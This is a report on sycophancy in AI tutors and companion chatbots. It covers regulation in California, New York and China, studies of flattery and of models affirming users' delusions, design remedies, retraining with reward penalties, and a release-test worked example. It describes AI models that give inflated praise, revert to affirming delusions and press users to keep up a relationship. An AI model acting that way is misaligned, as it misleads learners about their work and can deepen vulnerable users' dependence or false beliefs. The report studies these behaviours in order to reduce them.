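Notifications will be off by default, and children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes these limits. These duties begin on 1 July 2027. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

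The rule on praise is close to this report's definition of inflated praise, but the law has no test for when praise is disproportionate. A company could use an audit comparing its chatbot's comments with teachers' comments as evidence that it took reasonable measures. The law will also require independent safety audits from 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Until then, most small companion and tutoring companies will have to follow the rule on praise without an outside audit.

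A tutor's design determines whether these laws cover it. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A tutor with a name, a personality and a memory might qualify. Adam's Law exempts colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only for education, but has no such exemption for products used in schools.

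Adam's Law may also leave a gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards them, including the break reminders, and doesn't delay the deletion to a later date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old duties would end six months before the new ones begin.

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower. Companies must have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) they must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. These duties don't restrict praise, and Cheng and colleagues found that knowing a reply came from an AI didn't significantly weaken the effect of its approval. The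 New York State Senate's *General Business Law* now also lists an article on unsafe AI companion features for minors, which anyone selling to children there should check.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children. The inquiry doesn't set rules, but the FTC can already act against deceptive selling. Chen and Hiniker cite its case against Match Group, a dating company that used messages such as "someone likes you" to sell subscriptions and is now subject to a permanent order.

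China's rules address dependence more broadly than the laws in California and New York. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a human personality and have an ongoing emotional interaction with the user, but not ordinary customer service or question-and-answer tools. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency among the risks that led the authorities to act. For minors, the rules ban content that could trigger extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

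## Changing the feedback and checking the result

Once a company knows where its product's flattery comes from, it can choose a remedy. Adding an instruction to the system prompt takes almost no work. Creating a template for comments takes more, redesigning what happens after a mistake takes more again, and retraining the model usually takes the most. It makes sense to start with the easier remedies, but any of them can fail, so the company has to check the result each time.

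### Instructions

A single instruction can remove most of a model's sycophancy on questions of fact. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. The model gave sycophantic replies to 42 of them (9.6%). Telling it in the system prompt to be truthful cut this to 9 (2.1%), and a more elaborate system that the researchers designed cut it to 6 (1.4%). The difference of three replies between the two methods could easily be chance. Buyers have reason to ask for this comparison before paying for a complicated safeguard.

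Instructions can also change replies that were already fine. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) warns that safeguards applied to every reply can spoil correct answers. A tutor told to be more critical could likewise invent faults in good essays, so a company should test a new instruction on strong work as well as weak.

An instruction given late in a long conversation may work only briefly. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes small experiments in which simulated users made delusional claims. Partway through, Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess the conversation. Each time, the model pushed back, then returned to affirming the user within a few turns. It criticised the same claims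 correctly when given them outside the conversation. Luthra ran most of the tests on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Luthra suspects that the model was following the example of its own earlier replies, but didn't test this. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how delusional content passes between people and chatbots, offers some support. In that study, chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies did more to sustain such content than the influence users and chatbots had on each other. An instruction should therefore be in place from the first message. A company could also try having a second copy of the model judge the user's claims without seeing the conversation.

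Telling the model what to do, as well as what to notice, also helps. Aquilina and colleagues used 4,200 simulated conversations to test prompts that asked six models to assess the user's state. The models recognised distress about equally well in users with and without delusions, but differed in whether they acted on it. Prompts that mentioned delusions and gave explicit guidance made the models agree with delusions less. In a Georgia Tech simulation from October 2026, one instruction cut agreement with delusions by 73.8%. If that is a relative reduction, a model that had agreed in 60% of its replies would still agree in about 16%.

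Another approach is to give the model up-to-date information about the user. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) created simulated users from the posts of people who wrote often in forums about psychosis-like experiences. Over 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, these users' language became steadily more like that of the forums. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot received a running score of that resemblance. But the score measures wording, and a chatbot could lower it by changing the subject, so the result doesn't show that anyone's beliefs would weaken.

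Teaching students how to use an assistant can also improve their results. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials with about 300 econometrics students in Chile, who all had access to a ChatGPT assistant for their course. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third received emails encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but marks did not improve. Before the final exam, about half received emails explaining how to use the assistant as a tutor, with prompts for practice questions and step-by-step reasoning. Their exam scores were 0.21 standard deviations higher than the other students', and their pass rate was 12 percentage points higher.

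The emails may have helped partly by reminding students to practise. The result is still encouraging for schools, because three emails cost very little. They also gave students something specific to do, unlike a general warning against over-use.

### Feedback templates

A template controls the form of each comment, so it can prevent praise that isn't about anything specific. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors from university writing centres and then built a prototype called Writor, described in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*. Writor shows a student's draft beside a set of cards, at first up to three with praise and five with criticism. Each card links to a highlighted passage, so the student can see which words are being praised.

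Writor can also use the student's strengths to explain a criticism. When she presses a button marked "Find Example", it searches her draft for a passage that could help her act on the criticism. In the essay about school start times, the criticism would be that the last sentence needs support. Writor could show her how to fix it, and that she is able to, by pointing to her comparison of nine hours' sleep with six, where she supported a claim with figures.

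Two of the researchers checked 36 of Writor's compliments and judged that all of them suited the sentence and 33 were specific to its details. Writor's praise was 20% more specific and 52% more positive in tone than praise from a simple prompt. The added specificity is an improvement, but the more positive tone could be a sign of inflated praise, since the comparison didn't test whether the passages deserved it.

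Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers then tried the prototype. They rated its balance of praise and criticism at 3.84 out of 5, but its overall helpfulness at 3.00. They thought its feedback was better than that of other AI tools but worse than that of instructors or writing centre tutors. No students took part, so the study didn't test whether Writor improves their writing or their judgement of it.

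The main risk with such a template is that it becomes a quota. If the software fills three praise cards for every draft, a weak essay gets as many compliments as a strong one. A better template would let the model leave the praise cards empty. The company can check whether weaker essays get less praise by submitting essays of different quality and counting the filled praise cards.

### Letting students correct their own mistakes

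A product can also change what happens after a mistake. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback in an online experiment with 400 US adults who could not initially turn a simple fencing problem into an equation. They practised on three such problems. In one, a rectangular yard had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and the correct equation was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

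After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third group saw all of this and, if their answer was wrong, a few sentences from an LLM about their particular error.

The remaining group talked to a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions. It ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and had instructions to withhold the answer and break the problem into smaller parts. If the participant still hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor provided the equation. Everyone then took a test without help. The table shows the scores on three harder versions of the practice problems.

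| Feedback | Test score | Practice time | Interest (out of 6) | Frustration (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 6.8 minutes | 4.20 | 3.13 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes | 4.14 | 3.23 |
| General and personal explanation | 42% | 7.3 minutes | 4.20 | 3.05 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 13.3 minutes | 4.65 | 2.53 |

The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On the test, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that received explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. Both findings contradicted the researchers' prediction that the tutoring would bring no extra learning and feel more burdensome.

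The gain in learning is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5. Participants showed no detectable gain on two other questions, which went beyond the skills they had practised. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

People who received any kind of explanation or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than those who saw only the correct answer, but they didn't score significantly higher. Personal explanations had no detectable advantage over general ones.

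### Confidence without inflated praise

Asher and colleagues think the tutoring worked because it turned failures into successes. A student who makes a mistake and then sees the answer has still failed at the problem. If she finds the answer herself after two or three questions, she has evidence that she can solve such problems. In Bandura's theory, this kind of experience builds self-efficacy, and the tutor doesn't need to exaggerate the success because it is real.

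Within the tutored group, people who corrected more of their errors did better on the test, enjoyed the session more and felt less frustrated. This fits the theory, but it may only mean that more able people corrected more errors. The main results also don't include self-efficacy. The nearest measure is people's own rating of how well the session prepared them for the test, which was 0.52 standard deviations higher in the tutored group than in the groups with explanations. That difference is larger than the difference in test scores, so a company that copies this design should also check whether learners' confidence matches their performance.

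The experiment didn't separate success from praise either. In the published sample conversation, a participant proposes the incorrect equation x + 2y = 500. The tutor replies, "You're off to a great start by using the variables x and y!" The problem had told participants to use x and y, so the praise is inflated. A plain reply would have been "That equation leaves out one side. What would the perimeter be if there were no gate?"

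Later, the participant removes a whole side to allow for the gate, then realises that only ten feet are missing and gets the equation right. The tutor calls this a "fantastic job". It could have said, "Yes. You took away a whole side at first, then worked out that the gate was only part of it." That reply would be accurate process praise and would remind the participant how they solved the problem. A trial could compare the two styles using the same questions.

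### Tutors that students don't use

A tutor can't help students correct their mistakes if they never ask for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy that gives hints instead of answers. For two years, children who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools had daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued with their usual lessons and software.

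The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year on average, and by 0.08 in the second year. Earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy exercises without AI. The children also hardly used the AI tutor. In the second year, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical child messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

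Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that 0.14 is a better measure of the programme's effect. This figure also comes from the study. Children left the remedial sessions when their results improved, so on average only about 60% of those assigned to the programme were taking part at any time in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low divided the effect on everyone by this share:

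0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14

The calculation assumes that children gained nothing from the programme after leaving the sessions. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. Khan is also wrong to say that the researchers isolated the children who stayed all year. They explain that this comparison would be unfair, because the children who respond best are the ones who leave.

Khan is right that the comparison was demanding, since 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in their usual sessions. The figure of 0.14 estimates the effect of a full year on a child who takes part. A school deciding whether to buy the programme should expect 0.06 to 0.08 across all the children it enrols. Neither figure measures the effect of the AI tutor alone, because the programme also changed the exercises.

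A tutor that withholds answers may therefore protect learning, but students may not use it. One child told Khanmigo to "just give me it", in the researchers' paraphrase. The chess students, who could get the best move at once, had the opposite problem. A company that judges its tutor by how much students use it will be tempted to give away answers or make the hints more flattering.

But the trial can't show that withholding answers caused the low use, because no group had a version that gave them. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, and only about 15% of students opened it. Both products waited for students to ask questions, which takes effort, and students may not know what to ask.

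Opening the chat window for students doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use it. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change. The organisation has since built the tutor into the exercises themselves. The Socratic tutor in the experiment by Asher and colleagues also responded to every attempt without being asked, but its users were paid adults, who had more reason to reply than a bored student would.

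A companion experiment in the same Tennessee district suggests the structure around the tutor matters. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly gave more than 6,000 middle-school students maths software with or without AI help. Some also had to show mastery by getting three answers in a row right. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The mastery rule alone did not improve results on a test a week later. Combining AI with the mastery rule showed the most promise, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on one of the exercises students had practised.

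In the best-supported design, the tutor has the student try the problem first, helps after a mistake and then returns the student to the problem. It should also give the answer after a set number of failed attempts, so that nobody gets stuck. The company can test different limits, such as three and six attempts, by comparing students' scores on work done without the tutor.

### Changing a companion

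A companion has no correct answer to withhold, but its designer can change how it responds to the user's views and how strongly it encourages a relationship. A neutral style is the safest default for advice because, in the three-week trial described earlier, its users were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic version. Neutral replies can still fail because people often read them as approval. If a user describes a plan to humiliate a colleague, the companion needs to say what is wrong with the plan.

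A challenging style may make people think harder, but they like it less. It is therefore better suited to a user who has asked for criticism of a plan than to one who has just described a bereavement.

Users seem to lose little when a companion is less relationship-seeking. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier versions created more attachment but were no more helpful and did not improve wellbeing. A designer could start by removing claims to have feelings and pleas to stay, while keeping humour and memory of earlier conversations. The evidence doesn't show which of these features causes the attachment, so the designer should test them separately.

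Break reminders are easy to add, but at the three-hour intervals in California's and New York's laws, someone who opens a companion 20 times a day for eight minutes each time would not see one, because the total is only 160 minutes. Reminders should therefore also depend on the number of visits. The app should display them separately from the companion's messages, because a companion that says "I'll miss you, but you should rest" gives the user a reason to stay.

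A company can test reminders by randomly giving them to half its regular users. It should measure whether people find it easier to cut down their use, because many may dismiss the message and carry on.

Prompts to contact other people need to fit the conversation. "Have you told your brother how worried you are?" could lead to a useful phone call, but a standard line about talking to friends will soon become tiresome and may hurt someone who has none. The companion should not encourage a user to go back to a relative who has threatened her. A company can judge the prompts by whether users contact other people more and enjoy it, not by how many prompts the companion sends.

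Any of these changes can cause harm if it comes suddenly. Some users grieved when Replika removed a feature and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and the most dependent users are likely to suffer most. A company can introduce the less flattering version to new users first, since they aren't attached to the old one. It can give existing users several weeks' notice, explain what will change, and keep the companion's name and memories.

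A company can also make the change in steps. With a steering vector like the one Kirk and colleagues used, it could lower λ from 0.5 to 0 over two months. People in that trial came to like the colder versions more over time, which is encouraging, but they had never had a warmer version to miss. The company should tell users about the steps, because an unexplained change could distress them more than an announced one. But it should correct dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, the same day and give extra support to users who are upset.

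### Retraining

Retraining can change a model's habits more deeply than a prompt, and it may be the only cure if the reward model favours flattery. In the earlier worked example, raters' 60% preference gave a flattering reply 0.405 more reward than a plain one, and training raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 86%. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for undeserved praise. With a penalty of 0.6, the flattering reply would have 0.195 less reward than the plain one. Training would then multiply the odds of flattery by:

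e^(−0.195 / 0.1) = 0.14

The rate would fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

Penalizing undeserved praise works only if the training software can distinguish it from deserved praise. Suppose the original model praised 60% of good essays and raters liked that praise as much as undeserved praise. If the same penalty applied to all praise, training would cut the rate for good essays to about 18%. The model would flatter less but give good students too little credit. If the penalty applied only to particular phrases, the model might replace "Great job!" with flattery the penalty doesn't cover.

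The developer therefore needs examples of work at different levels, with teachers' judgements of how much praise each piece deserves. It must also repeat its tests of accuracy, safety and tone after training, which is one reason retraining is so expensive. A school or small company that buys access to someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but can ask the vendor for these test results or choose another model.

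### A release test

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it should compare the new version with the old one before release. A trial needs enough people to detect the effects that matter. For two groups of equal size, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. For d = 0.2:

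n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

About 390 people per group must therefore finish the trial. If a fifth are likely to drop out, the company should recruit 490 per group. It needs many more if it assigns whole classes to groups, because pupils in the same class tend to get similar results. If each class has 25 pupils and a tenth of the variation in marks is between classes, the number who must finish is 3.4 times as large, or about 1,330 pupils in 54 classes per group.

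Suppose a tutoring company wants to release a more encouraging version of its tutor. It randomly gives 400 students the current version and 400 the new one for four weeks. All 800 then predict their marks on an exam and take it without AI. The company includes students who stopped using the tutor, because otherwise the results would cover only the keenest. It also runs both versions on 500 weak essays, in an audit like the one described earlier.

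| Measure | Current version | New version | Difference (plausible range) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak essays that receive praise | 30% | 48% | +18 points (12 to 24) | +10 points |
| Average overestimate of exam mark | 6 marks | 10 marks | +4 marks (2 to 6) | +3 marks |
| Average exam mark without AI | 62 | 60 | −2 marks (−5 to +1) | −4 marks |
| Students still using the tutor in week four | 50% | 58% | +8 points (1 to 15) | None |

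The company sets the limits before it sees any results. For each of the first three measures, the whole plausible range must stay within the limit. A higher rate of users returning can support a release only if the version passes all three.

The new version fails all three, so the company should not release it, even though more students came back. Exam scores fell by two marks, and the true loss could be as large as five, which is more than the company had decided to accept. This result is the easiest to misread, because the drop is not statistically significant and a manager might therefore report that the new version did no harm.

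The rule also protects a less flattering version that students use less. Because everyone takes the exam, the average mark will fall if students abandon a tutor that was helping them. If use falls but marks don't, the lost sessions probably weren't teaching them much.

To test a companion, the company can replace the exam with the planned break proposed earlier and count the people whose distress crosses a threshold set in advance. Severe distress is rare, so this requires a larger trial, with about 760 people per group to detect an increase from 1% to 3% of users. The company should stop the trial early if serious cases accumulate in one group.

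It should repeat at least the audit whenever the underlying model changes, since an instruction that worked on the old model may not work on the new one.
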